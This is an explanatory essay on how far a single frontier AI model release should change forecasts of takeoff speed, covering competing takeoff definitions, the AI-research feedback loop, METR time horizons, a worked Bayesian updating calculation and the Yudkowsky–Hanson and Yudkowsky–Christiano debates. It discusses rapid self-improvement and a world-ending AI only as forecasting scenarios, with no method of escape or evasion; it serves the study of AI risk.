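# How much a single frontier model release should shift beliefs about takeoff speed

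## Takeoff speed and what a model release can reveal about it

Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to go from a specified level near human research ability to a specified level far above it. A fast takeoff takes months, and a slow one takes many years, which would give companies and governments more time to notice problems and respond. Much of the new public evidence about AI progress comes with the release of frontier models, the most capable systems that the leading companies release, and forecasters often revise their views within days. How much they should revise them depends first on what they are forecasting, and they do not all mean the same thing by "takeoff speed".

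### Where the clock starts and stops

Tom Davidson's quantitative report on takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and "readily" means that organizations would profit from switching and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. He admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few one-off successes such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

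Davidson's median for this interval is 3 years, or 5 years if only tasks in software and hardware research are counted. The economy-wide figure is shorter because Davidson expects AI to automate research first, so by the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it is already speeding up its own development. Davidson's best guess is that AI will take less than a year to go from matching human professionals at nearly everything to very significantly surpassing them, which is roughly what Nick Bostrom meant by takeoff in *Superintelligence*. So a person with one set of beliefs could say that takeoff will last three years, five years or less than one, depending on which definition they use.

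All of these intervals concern what AI could do. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, distinguishes this from "impact takeoff", the growth in what AI actually does, and weakly expects impact to lag behind capability if AI systems do what their makers intend. AI might take around 10 years to go from actually performing 20% of economic tasks to performing more than 95%.

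The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a series of milestones instead. An Automated Coder (AC) could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also matches the top human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, which makes human researchers obsolete. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), the last milestone, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that going from AC to ASI takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. That interval probably starts later than Davidson's and certainly ends later, so comparing their numbers alone doesn't show whether Lifland or Davidson expects the faster takeoff.

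A milestone's definition can change while its name stays the same. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which members of the same group published in 2025, a SAR had to do the best human researcher's job faster than the human, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The later model dropped the requirements for extra speed and many copies. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This weaker milestone comes earlier, so the interval from SAR to ASI became longer without any change in beliefs about the future.

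Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, measures takeoff speed by the amount of AI progress in a given period rather than the time needed to reach a given level. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, his median expectation was that once AI roughly matches the top human experts at AI research, four or five years' worth of progress at the familiar pace would happen in a single year. This measure doesn't require a definition of superintelligence, but it leaves open what capabilities five years of progress would produce.

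### Shorter timelines without a faster takeoff

Timelines are forecasts of when a given AI capability will arrive. Suppose a forecaster expects an Automated Coder in 2030 and superintelligence in 2033. A company then releases a model that is far better at long coding tasks than anyone had predicted. The forecaster learns that the improvement came from spending several times more on training than outsiders had assumed, and moves the Automated Coder to 2029. The bigger budget gives no reason to expect faster research once AI is doing it, so the forecaster also moves superintelligence a year earlier, to 2032. Takeoff, the time between the two, still lasts three years.

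(Real forecasts are distributions, and with those the subtraction can mislead. Greenblatt expects full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031 and AI that beats all humans at any job around 2033, and yet thinks the second will probably follow the first within a year. There is no contradiction. Take three equally likely futures, in which the two milestones fall in 2028 and 2029, in 2031 and 2050, and in 2034 and 2035. The median dates are 2031 and 2035, four years apart, but in two futures out of three the gap is one year.)

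Forecasts of timelines and takeoff speed can move in opposite directions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines. It also revised the forecasting model to reflect that a software improvement has no effect until a company has trained a system with it, which lowered the estimated chance of very fast takeoffs.

Still, timelines and takeoff speed are related. If human-level AI turns out to be easier to build than expected, the gap between partly capable and fully capable AI is probably smaller too. In Davidson's 2023 estimates, cutting the assumed training requirement by a factor of about 100,000 raised the probability of a takeoff shorter than one year from about 25% to about 40%. That is a modest shift for such an enormous change in the assumption, and it is hard to think of a single release that would justify a change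 that large. Daniel Kokotajlo, a colleague of Lifland's, is not sure that later timelines imply a slower takeoff, because if human-level AI comes late, the vast computing power accumulated by then might make takeoff extremely fast.

At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo expected little empirical evidence about takeoff speed in the following year. He thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than better estimates of the takeoff model's parameters. Those disputes are mostly about one mechanism.

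### The feedback loop

AI can help with AI research, and better AI can help more. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks this feedback loop into stages. A more capable model supplies more research labor. This raises the total research effort, which also includes the computing power for experiments, and more effort produces a more capable model. The main question is whether each cycle takes less time than the last when the stock of chips stays the same.

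Takeoff speed depends partly on the returns to research, meaning how much better the algorithms get for a given increase in research effort. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the cumulative effort makes the algorithms more than twice as efficient. The same chips can then do more than twice as much AI research, so each doubling of effort takes less time than the last. If doubling the effort makes the algorithms less than twice as efficient, each doubling takes longer and progress slows. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses this dividing line, and calls the accelerating case a "software intelligence explosion".

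The AI Futures Project frames the contest a little differently, as one between ideas getting harder to find and AI getting better at "research taste", the skill of picking the right experiments. On the group's median settings, the first effect outweighs the second. With improvements in taste alone, each doubling of the boost that AI gives to research would take 20% longer than the last, so a doubling that took ten months would be followed by one of twelve months and then one of more than fourteen. But in 38% of the simulations the doublings got faster, so the range of values the group found reasonable does not settle whether they would speed up or slow down.

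Computing power is the main potential bottleneck. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, so a huge AI workforce sharing a fixed number of chips might spend much of its time waiting. On the most extreme view, extra research labor barely helps unless the supply of chips grows faster too. Davidson finds a milder version more plausible, in which computing power caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. A related concern is that some algorithms pay off only in very large training runs. Past progress came while those runs were growing, so it may overstate what research could achieve with a fixed number of chips. Davidson accepts this point but guesses that the overstatement is small, given how companies probably measure their own progress.

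Even a large speed-up from AI does not settle whether the speed-up compounds. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra observed that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson read the same study as strong evidence for shorter timelines but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, which "could still go either way". METR had deep access to the company's internal evidence, and a model release gives outsiders much less.

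### What outsiders learn from a release

A release gives the public a date, a price and the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The price matters somewhat for takeoff because it affects how many copies of the model a company could afford to run. Most of the attention goes to the scores, and forecasters rely on two ways of summarizing them.

The first is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. METR's researchers proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the frontier time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,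 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

People often misread a model's time horizon, which describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works. Models usually finish several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do any two-hour job. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon estimates also have wide error bars.

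The other measure is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, 41 by Epoch AI's description, to place models on a single scale. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch infers each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on several, and success on harder benchmarks counts for more. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so the 20 points between those two models would correspond to about four doublings. A broad index is harder to distort than a single benchmark, but developers can still tune a model to well-known tests, and a specialized model can score low despite being excellent in its own field.

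Readers can't tell from either number why a model is good. A surprisingly high score could come from a larger training budget, a human researcher's idea, or thousands of AI agents improving the training code. The last explanation is directly relevant to the feedback loop and the first hardly at all, but the score would be the same. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR, explains why it is hard for outsiders to estimate a research speed-up from a time horizon. Doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, and the estimate requires knowing how much time people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand.

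Companies hold that kind of data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much of AI research companies have automated, and propose that companies track measures such as researchers' use of time, headcount and capital's share of spending. Davidson wants companies to publish how well their newest algorithms perform when trained with the previous year's computing power, which would give a much better estimate of the returns to research. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, after OpenAI had published its own. But Kaplan notes that labs rarely share such data. When METR got inside access to Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had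 found most informative.

A release also doesn't reveal how far the company's best internal model is ahead of the public one, which may be a lot or hardly at all. Companies can delay or hurry a launch for commercial reasons, so a chart of public models by launch date may show a different pace from that of the research behind them.

### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

In statistics, a prior is the probability a person assigns to a hypothesis before an observation, and a posterior is the probability they assign to it afterward. How much the two should differ depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival.

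Suppose a strong new model comes out, and a forecaster's prior is Lifland's 30% for a climb from AC to ASI in under a year. The forecaster has to estimate how likely a model this strong was by this date if takeoff will be that fast, and how likely it was if takeoff will be slower. If those estimates are 60% and 50%, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and the forecaster's probability should rise only to about 34%. The ratio should be near one when people on both sides of the dispute had already predicted that the next model would be much better than the last. A large ratio requires an observation that one side expected and the other thought improbable.

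## How far one release can move an estimate: a worked calculation

The forecaster who went from 30% to 34% guessed two probabilities, 60% and 50%. A measured gain on a scale such as the time horizon requires less guessing, because the likelihood ratio follows from what each side predicted and how noisy the measurement is. With plausible numbers, even a release that looks shocking should move a belief about takeoff speed by only a couple of percentage points.

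### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% means odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. For two rival hypotheses, the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives the relation between beliefs before and after an observation as

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}$$

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises odds of 0.43 to 0.51, which corresponds to the 34% probability above. How far a given ratio moves an estimate depends on the starting probability. A ratio of 2 raises an estimate of 50% to 67%, but raises one of 5% only to about 10%.

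Now suppose the dispute is about the trend. One side thinks the time horizon doubles quickly, the other that it doubles slowly. It helps to count gains in doublings, so that a fourfold rise is a gain of 2. If the doubling time is $d$ months, then $t$ months should bring $t/d$ doublings. Call the predicted gains $m_F$ for the fast trend and $m_S$ for the slow one. The observed gain $g$ will miss the true prediction by some error, and if that error follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation $s$, the probability density of seeing $g$ when the prediction is $m$ is proportional to

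$$\exp\left(-\frac{(g-m)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

Dividing the fast version by the slow one and simplifying gives the likelihood ratio:

$$R = \exp\left(\frac{(m_F - m_S)\left(g - \frac{m_F+m_S}{2}\right)}{s^2}\right)$$

So the ratio depends on how far apart the two predictions were, how far the result landed from their midpoint, and how large the error is. A result exactly at the midpoint gives a ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's beliefs. The formula squares the error, so halving it makes the exponent four times as large.

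### One surprising release

In this invented example, the rival doubling times are 7 months and 3.5 months. The first is METR's original estimate, and the second falls within the range of 3 to 5 months that METR's first report suggested might apply since 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's later Time Horizon 1.1 update. A new model comes out 3.5 months after the previous best one, so the slow trend implies a gain of 0.5 doublings and the fast trend implies 1. The measured gain is 1.5 doublings, more than either trend implies. If the old model had a horizon of two hours, the new one has a horizon of about five hours and forty minutes.

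The predictions differ by 0.5 doublings, and the result is 0.75 above their midpoint. If the error is 1 doubling, the exponent is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and the likelihood ratio is about 1.45. The ratio is low despite the big jump because, with an error this large, a gain of at least 1.5 doublings would occur about one time in six even if the slow trend were true.

The error of 1 doubling is partly measurement error. According to METR (2026), the error bars on a model's time horizon have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, though they were wider for Claude Opus 4.5. Those are 95% intervals, so they imply a standard deviation of about half a doubling for one model and about 0.7 doublings for the difference between two models with unrelated errors. The rest covers everything else that can put a release above or below the trend, such as the timing of the launch or how well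 the model happens to suit the test tasks or the software the testers run it in.

### From the trend to takeoff

A ratio of 1.45 is evidence about the trend, which is not the same as takeoff speed. The horizon could be doubling every 3.5 months because companies are using up a one-time gain. Progress could also be unremarkable until AI does most of the research, and then speed up enormously.

The post *METR Time Horizons* is a real example of accepting a fast trend without expecting it to continue. It put recent growth at tenfold per year but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a score) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues found capabilities still improving rapidly, but the post's reasoning was sensible.

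So the forecaster needs a second pair of probabilities for the link between trend and takeoff. Say that a fast trend has probability 0.6 if takeoff will be fast and 0.4 if takeoff will be slow. Under each takeoff hypothesis, the probability of the observed gain is then a mixture of its probabilities under the two trends, and the likelihood ratio for takeoff becomes

$$\frac{0.6R + 0.4}{0.4R + 0.6}$$

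With $R$ at 1.45, this comes to about 1.08. A forecaster who gave fast takeoff 30% should now give it about 31.6%. The same release raises their belief in the fast trend from 46% (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) to 55%. They could easily mistake that nine-point shift for a change in their estimate of fast takeoff, which rose by less than two points.

The 0.6 and 0.4 are also invented, but there is reason to think the real link is weak. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. Epoch warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's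 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Takeoff depends heavily on how good AI gets at choosing good research questions, which is closer to designing an evaluation than to fixing a bug.

Someone who thinks AI's own contributions already explain most of the fast trend would put the two probabilities further apart. That view is reasonable, and it would change the answer a lot.

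### Six surprises in a row

Suppose five more releases follow, each as surprising as the first and with its own independent error. Likelihood ratios from independent evidence multiply, so their logarithms add. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends the logarithmic form for getting a feel for the strength of evidence. The six logarithms of 0.375 sum to 2.25, which corresponds to a combined ratio of about 9.5 in favor of the fast trend. The forecaster's belief in that trend rises from 46% to 89%.

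Setting $R$ to 9.5 in the formula gives a ratio of 1.39, which raises the belief in fast takeoff from 30% to only about 37%. However large $R$ gets, the ratio for takeoff can't exceed 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Evidence about the trend can therefore move a 30% belief only between about 22%, for someone certain of the slow trend, and about 39%, for someone certain of the fast trend.

The six releases all bear on takeoff through a single fact, the trend, so they should not be treated as six separate pieces of evidence. Multiplying by one release's ratio of 1.08 six times would put the takeoff estimate at 40%, which is higher than complete certainty about the trend would justify. A forecaster makes the same mistake by raising their estimate a little after every strong release without ever checking what the increases add up to.

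### When a large update is right

The result depends on the error and on the link between the trend and takeoff speed, so the table varies both. It shows what a 30% belief in fast takeoff should become after one release with a gain of 1.5 doublings. "0.9 / 0.1" means that a fast trend has probability 0.9 under fast takeoff and 0.1 under slow takeoff.

| Error in the gain | Link 0.6 / 0.4 | Link 0.75 / 0.25 | Link 0.9 / 0.1 |
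|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 32% | 34% | 37% |
| 0.5 doublings | 36% | 45% | 57% |
| 0.25 doublings | 39% | 56% | 79% |

The kind of revision people often make in the week after a launch is justified only if the measurement is accurate and the link is strong, because better measurement alone soon reaches the cap and a stronger link adds little while the measurement is noisy. With the weak link, reducing the error to half a doubling achieves most of the possible gain from better measurement. After that, a forecaster would learn more about takeoff from direct evidence about the feedback loop, such as how much a company's algorithms improved on a fixed number of chips.

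Waiting also makes the two trends easier to tell apart. After 3.5 months their predictions differ by half a doubling, so a gain exactly on the fast trend gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.13 in its favor. After 14 months the slow trend predicts 2 doublings and the fast trend predicts 4. With the same error, a gain of 4 doublings then gives a ratio of about 7.4.

### The assumptions that carry the result

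The calculation allows only two trends. This does little harm when the measurement error is 1 doubling, but it can do a lot when the measurement is precise. In the bottom row of the table, a gain of 1.5 is two standard deviations above the fast prediction and four above the slow one. Neither hypothesis fits well, but the formula still gives the fast trend more than 99% because the slow one fits so much worse. Suppose we had given a prior probability of 5% to a level shift, in which the slow trend continues but a new training method adds a single extra doubling. That hypothesis predicts a gain of exactly 1.5. After the release, its probability rises to about 45%, and the fast trend gets about 55% instead of more than 99%.

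*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's results for models up to GPT-5.2, and all four fitted about equally well. The average forecast for tasks that take a person 125 years was July 2032 under steady doubling and December 2029 under accelerating growth. One curve it tried reaches infinity at a finite date, which is about as close as a trend line gets to a very fast takeoff. The data hardly moved the estimate of that date from the prior, so on this question all of METR's data had a likelihood ratio near 1.

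Counting in doublings also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models from their results on 228 tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model crossing that range would show a large gain under either trend. The best models are now well past it, so the problem mostly affects older points on the chart, but those points help determine the trend used to judge new models.

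The other important assumption is that the errors are independent, and it can fail in either direction. If the errors come from mismeasuring models, the errors in successive gains partly cancel, because overrating one model makes the gain up to it too large and the next gain too small. If six releases over 21 months add up to exactly 6 doublings, as the fast trend predicts, the ratio is only about 2.1 with independent errors in each gain. If the only error is in measuring the first and last models, and comes to 1 doubling for the pair, the ratio is about 90. This is why METR stands by its long-run slope and sees no point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

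*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) supports that attitude. This reanalysis examined the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error of plausible size moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that inflates every model's horizon by the same factor cancels out when one compares models.

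Some errors don't cancel out because they push successive gains in the same direction. No person completed most of METR's longer tasks, so their human times are estimates. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, the apparent acceleration in 2025 could be inaccurate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time. If the errors in the six surprising gains had a correlation of 0.5, the six would carry less evidence than two independent releases, and the belief in fast takeoff would rise to 33% instead of 37%.

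None of this touches the cap of 39%, which depends only on the prior and on the link.

### What a forecaster should expect to believe later

Before a release, a forecaster can already work out what each possible result would do to their estimate. Those possible estimates have to satisfy a constraint, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*: the average of the beliefs one might hold afterward, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the belief one holds now. For a hypothesis $H$ and an event $E$ that may or may not happen,

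$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

This follows from splitting the probability of $H$ into the cases where $E$ happens and the cases where it doesn't. If seeing $E$ would raise the belief in $H$, not seeing $E$ must lower it. Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who wrote in 1631 about witch trials in which the accusers took both fear and calm in a prisoner as proof of guilt. A forecaster breaks the same rule by reading a strong model as a sign of fast takeoff and a weak one as a sign that the company is holding back something stronger.

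The constraint is on the average change in belief, not on which direction is more likely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI risk, gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. That person should expect, with 99% confidence, to become slightly more certain. The 1% chance of dropping to zero balances the 99% chance of a small increase.

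An expected release should therefore shift beliefs only slightly. If a forecaster is 90% sure that a model at least this good will appear by spring, its appearance can multiply the probability they assign to any hypothesis by at most 1/0.9. A 30% belief in fast takeoff could rise to 33%, but only if fast takeoff made the release certain. With the 0.6 / 0.4 link, the effect is much smaller. If the chance of such a model by spring is 95% under the fast trend and 85% under the slow one, the overall chance is about 90%, and the model's arrival raises the 30% to roughly 30.5%.

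Carlsmith draws out a related limit: nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-$x$ chance that their probability for something will grow $x$-fold. Someone at 5% on a takeoff of under a year should be at least 90% sure that they will never reach 50%. (The same principle underlies a test for whether a person's forecasts move around too much over time.)

Carlsmith thinks people break these limits because a distant model feels abstract and a real one doesn't. He imagines someone in 2023 who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their probability should already be 42%. But in 2023 they might say 10% or 18%, then jump to 50% when the model arrives just as they predicted. Carlsmith had made a similar mistake himself. In an earlier report he gave a 65% chance to advanced, agentic AI by 2070 and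 a 5% chance to catastrophe, which implied that he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8% once he saw such systems. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened than that, and decided that 5% had been too low.

Forecasters can apply this to takeoff by writing down, before a launch, what they would believe after a strong, an ordinary and a poor result, then checking that the average, weighted by how likely each result is, equals their current estimate. If it doesn't, either the current estimate or the planned updates are wrong.

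### Quiet months

If strong releases raise a forecast of takeoff speed, their absence must lower it, but few people announce that they have revised their view because nothing came out this quarter.

Suppose a notable release has a 30% chance of happening in any given month if the trend is fast and a 15% chance if it is slow. The chance of three months without one is then 34% if the trend is fast and 61% if it is slow. With the 0.6 / 0.4 link, three such months should lower the forecaster's 30% estimate to 27.7%. If at least one notable release does appear in those months, and the forecaster learns nothing else about it, the estimate should rise to 32.2%. The two outcomes are about equally likely, so the revised estimates average out to 30%. A forecaster who made only the upward revisions would raise the estimate by a couple of points every few months, even if nothing had changed.

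A year without a release would lower the belief to 23.5%, close to the floor of 22%. So the weak link limits the evidence from periods without releases just as it limits the evidence from releases.

Forecasts of dates move more in quiet periods than forecasts of takeoff speed do. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction*, a 2022 post on forecasting method, works out how the probability that something will happen by a deadline should change while it hasn't happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to some AI milestone within two years, with the same risk of it happening at every moment. After one year without it, the probability should be about 37%, a drop of 23 points even without any news, because half of the time in which the milestone could have happened has gone. Takeoff speed has no such deadline. A quiet period lowers the probability of a fast takeoff only to the extent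 that a quiet period was less likely if takeoff will be fast.

The forecaster also has to be sure that the period was quiet. A gap on METR's chart may only mean that nobody has measured the latest models yet. METR has limited capacity, and it sometimes publishes a model's time horizon long after the model's release or skips the model.

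## AlphaGo Zero and the Olympiad gold bet: predictions made after and before a result

The forecaster in the worked calculation knew what each side had predicted before the release, but in real arguments about takeoff speed, people often decide what their side would have predicted only after seeing the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a longtime proponent of fast takeoff, has argued both after a result and before one. In 2017 he and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that had already succeeded. A few years later he and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected a gradual takeoff, put probabilities on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), more than three years before one did. The update calculated from those probabilities is smaller than the one Christiano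 had planned.

### Go without human games

DeepMind, Google's AI lab, announced AlphaGo Zero on October 18, 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had trained on games between human experts, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. In each position, a single neural network suggested promising moves, and a search procedure looked ahead to find the best ones. The network then trained on the results, which improved its suggestions for the next round of games.

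*More AI self training victories* (2017) reported that after three days and nearly five million games of self-training, AlphaGo Zero beat an earlier, human-trained version by 100 games to none. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's AI chips, compared with 48 for the earlier version. By December DeepMind had generalized the method into AlphaZero. According to *Truth From Zero?* (2017), AlphaZero needed only the rules of a two-player strategy game and a lot of hardware.

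Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of a debate with Hanson that went back to 2008. They had argued about whether one AI system could "foom", or improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world combined. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Hanson thought an AI's architecture mattered less than accumulated knowledge and specialized components, which many companies would build and sell to each other. But AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and a single lab had built it from fairly simple parts. Go programs had also gone from posing no threat to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years. However, most of Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff had rested on self-improvement, and no AI had redesigned itself along the way.

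Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed game, well suited to self-play, and that AlphaGo was nowhere near a general AI. But he argued that if even general AI will advance slowly and one domain at a time, narrow AI shouldn't be advancing like this.

Hanson replied that the dispute had always been about how fast one system's abilities could grow, compared with everyone else's, across tasks as varied as the whole economy. Programmers have long had simple tools that beat humans at narrow tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more of them. Most real problems take complicated combinations of tools, in which architecture matters less than a lot of detail. Hanson had never claimed that all the simple tools had been found, so he didn't see how finding another could be much evidence either way. He thought better evidence would come from how complex the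 most broadly capable systems turn out to be. In *How Different AGI Software*, another post about progress in Go, he allowed that a single innovation can sometimes make a big difference, but argued that most value comes from many small ones.

### Choosing the ratio afterward

Yudkowsky seems right that the result counted for something, since Hanson had stressed accumulated knowledge and AlphaGo Zero did better at a hard game without any. But it is very hard to say how much, because neither man's post gives a probability he had assigned to such a program beforehand. Events turned out more extreme than Yudkowsky's own side of the debate, and he admits that he wouldn't have forecast AlphaGo's success and that he "lost money betting against the speed" of its progress.

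So the result was unlikely on both views, and the likelihood ratio compares two small probabilities that somebody has to guess. Suppose Yudkowsky says that a program like this by 2017 had a 6% chance on his view and a 2% chance on Hanson's. The ratio is 3, and a 30% belief in fast takeoff should rise to 56%. If Hanson instead says 6% and 5%, the ratio is 1.2 and the belief should rise to 34%. Both pairs of estimates sound reasonable, but nobody can check them against a record, and people are poor at recalling what they would have said before the result.

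How strongly the event favors one view also depends on how it is described. "One lab builds a simple program that masters Go without human games" sounds much more likely under Yudkowsky's view, while "Somebody finds another simple tool that beats humans at a narrow task" sounds about equally likely under both. Each man used roughly the description that suited him, probably without meaning to.

Quick readings of a result can also go wrong simply because later results contradict them. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) analyzed the original AlphaGo's match against a top professional while the program was winning game three. AlphaGo then lost game four, and Yudkowsky added a note that the loss at least partially invalidated the post.

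The surprise may not favor a fast takeoff overall. Yudkowsky later observed that if simple systems can reach human level just by using more computing power, AI might spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence. That would be a slower takeoff by the definition used here.

### Two pictures of the years before takeoff

In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds section by section, and then the two argued directly. MIRI (2021) published the exchange that November.

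In his essay, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He expected AI to become useful gradually, starting with what he called "crappy coding assistants" and then slightly less crappy ones. Around the time AI contributed roughly as much to AI research as humans did, its impact would take about a year to double, not weeks. The next doublings could come faster, perhaps in six months and then three, so Christiano's gradual takeoff is still quick by ordinary standards. It is distinct because the world would see enormous economic effects first.

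Yudkowsky expected no such period. He and Christiano agreed that powerful AI will have technical precursors, but he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology would have even 10% of the impact (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He noted that chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have not built spaceships. He also gave the example of a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average but grows without limit at 1.001. He expected regulation to keep much of what early AI could do out of the economy, so he thought economic growth might stay at around 5% a year until a sufficiently general AI ended the world.

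Christiano also thought Yudkowsky greatly overestimated how far AlphaZero broke with the trend. He argued that few people had spent much money on Go before DeepMind did, so a large investment could produce a large jump. By the time of very powerful AI, companies would already have spent trillions on AI research. He guessed that a chart of playing strength against research spending would look fairly smooth, but he hadn't studied the history closely and said he shouldn't get much credit for a guess about something that had already happened.

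### Why a bet was hard to find

Christiano offered to bet on nearly anything, reasoning that if Yudkowsky's view explained AlphaGo better than his own did, it should also predict something else better.

The trouble was that Christiano and Yudkowsky both forecast the next few years mostly by extending current trends. Yudkowsky's confident claims were about AI well beyond human level, and he thought any given trend might hold or break before then. Also, Christiano cared about investment, revenue and output, while Yudkowsky cared more about what AI could do in a demonstration, whether or not it made money.

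Economic growth would have been the obvious subject for a bet, since their views differed most there. Christiano gave a 25% chance that automation would drive real growth above 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky thought this much less likely. But he could hardly win before 2045 unless the end of the world was visibly close, and Christiano agreed that this was an unsatisfying way to settle a bet. A question about the last years before takeoff bears directly on the dispute, but it is resolved when it is nearly too late to use the answer.

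They ended up with mathematics. Yudkowsky thought automated theorem proving might leap ahead within a few years, and Christiano thought that quite unlikely.

### The terms

Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from February 2022, records his and Yudkowsky's forecasts of whether an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold at the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 Olympiad, under the time limits and other rules of an existing challenge for AI developers. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave a probability below 4% that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth of six. Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

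Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had thought about his forecast for long. Christiano first put the chance of gold by the end of 2025 at less than 4%, then raised it after reading old Olympiad papers and noticing how often solving only four problems was enough for gold. Yudkowsky doubled the roughly 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting site, though that forecast also required the developers to make the AI public.

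Christiano wrote down what he would conclude from a gold medal, which is much rarer than writing down a forecast. He might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard" (fast and abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%. If the AI won without solving the hardest problem, he would raise both somewhat less.

These plans are consistent with conservation of expected evidence. If he gives gold an 8% chance and would move from 30% to 50% after seeing it, then no gold should move him from 30% to about 28%, a barely noticeable drop.

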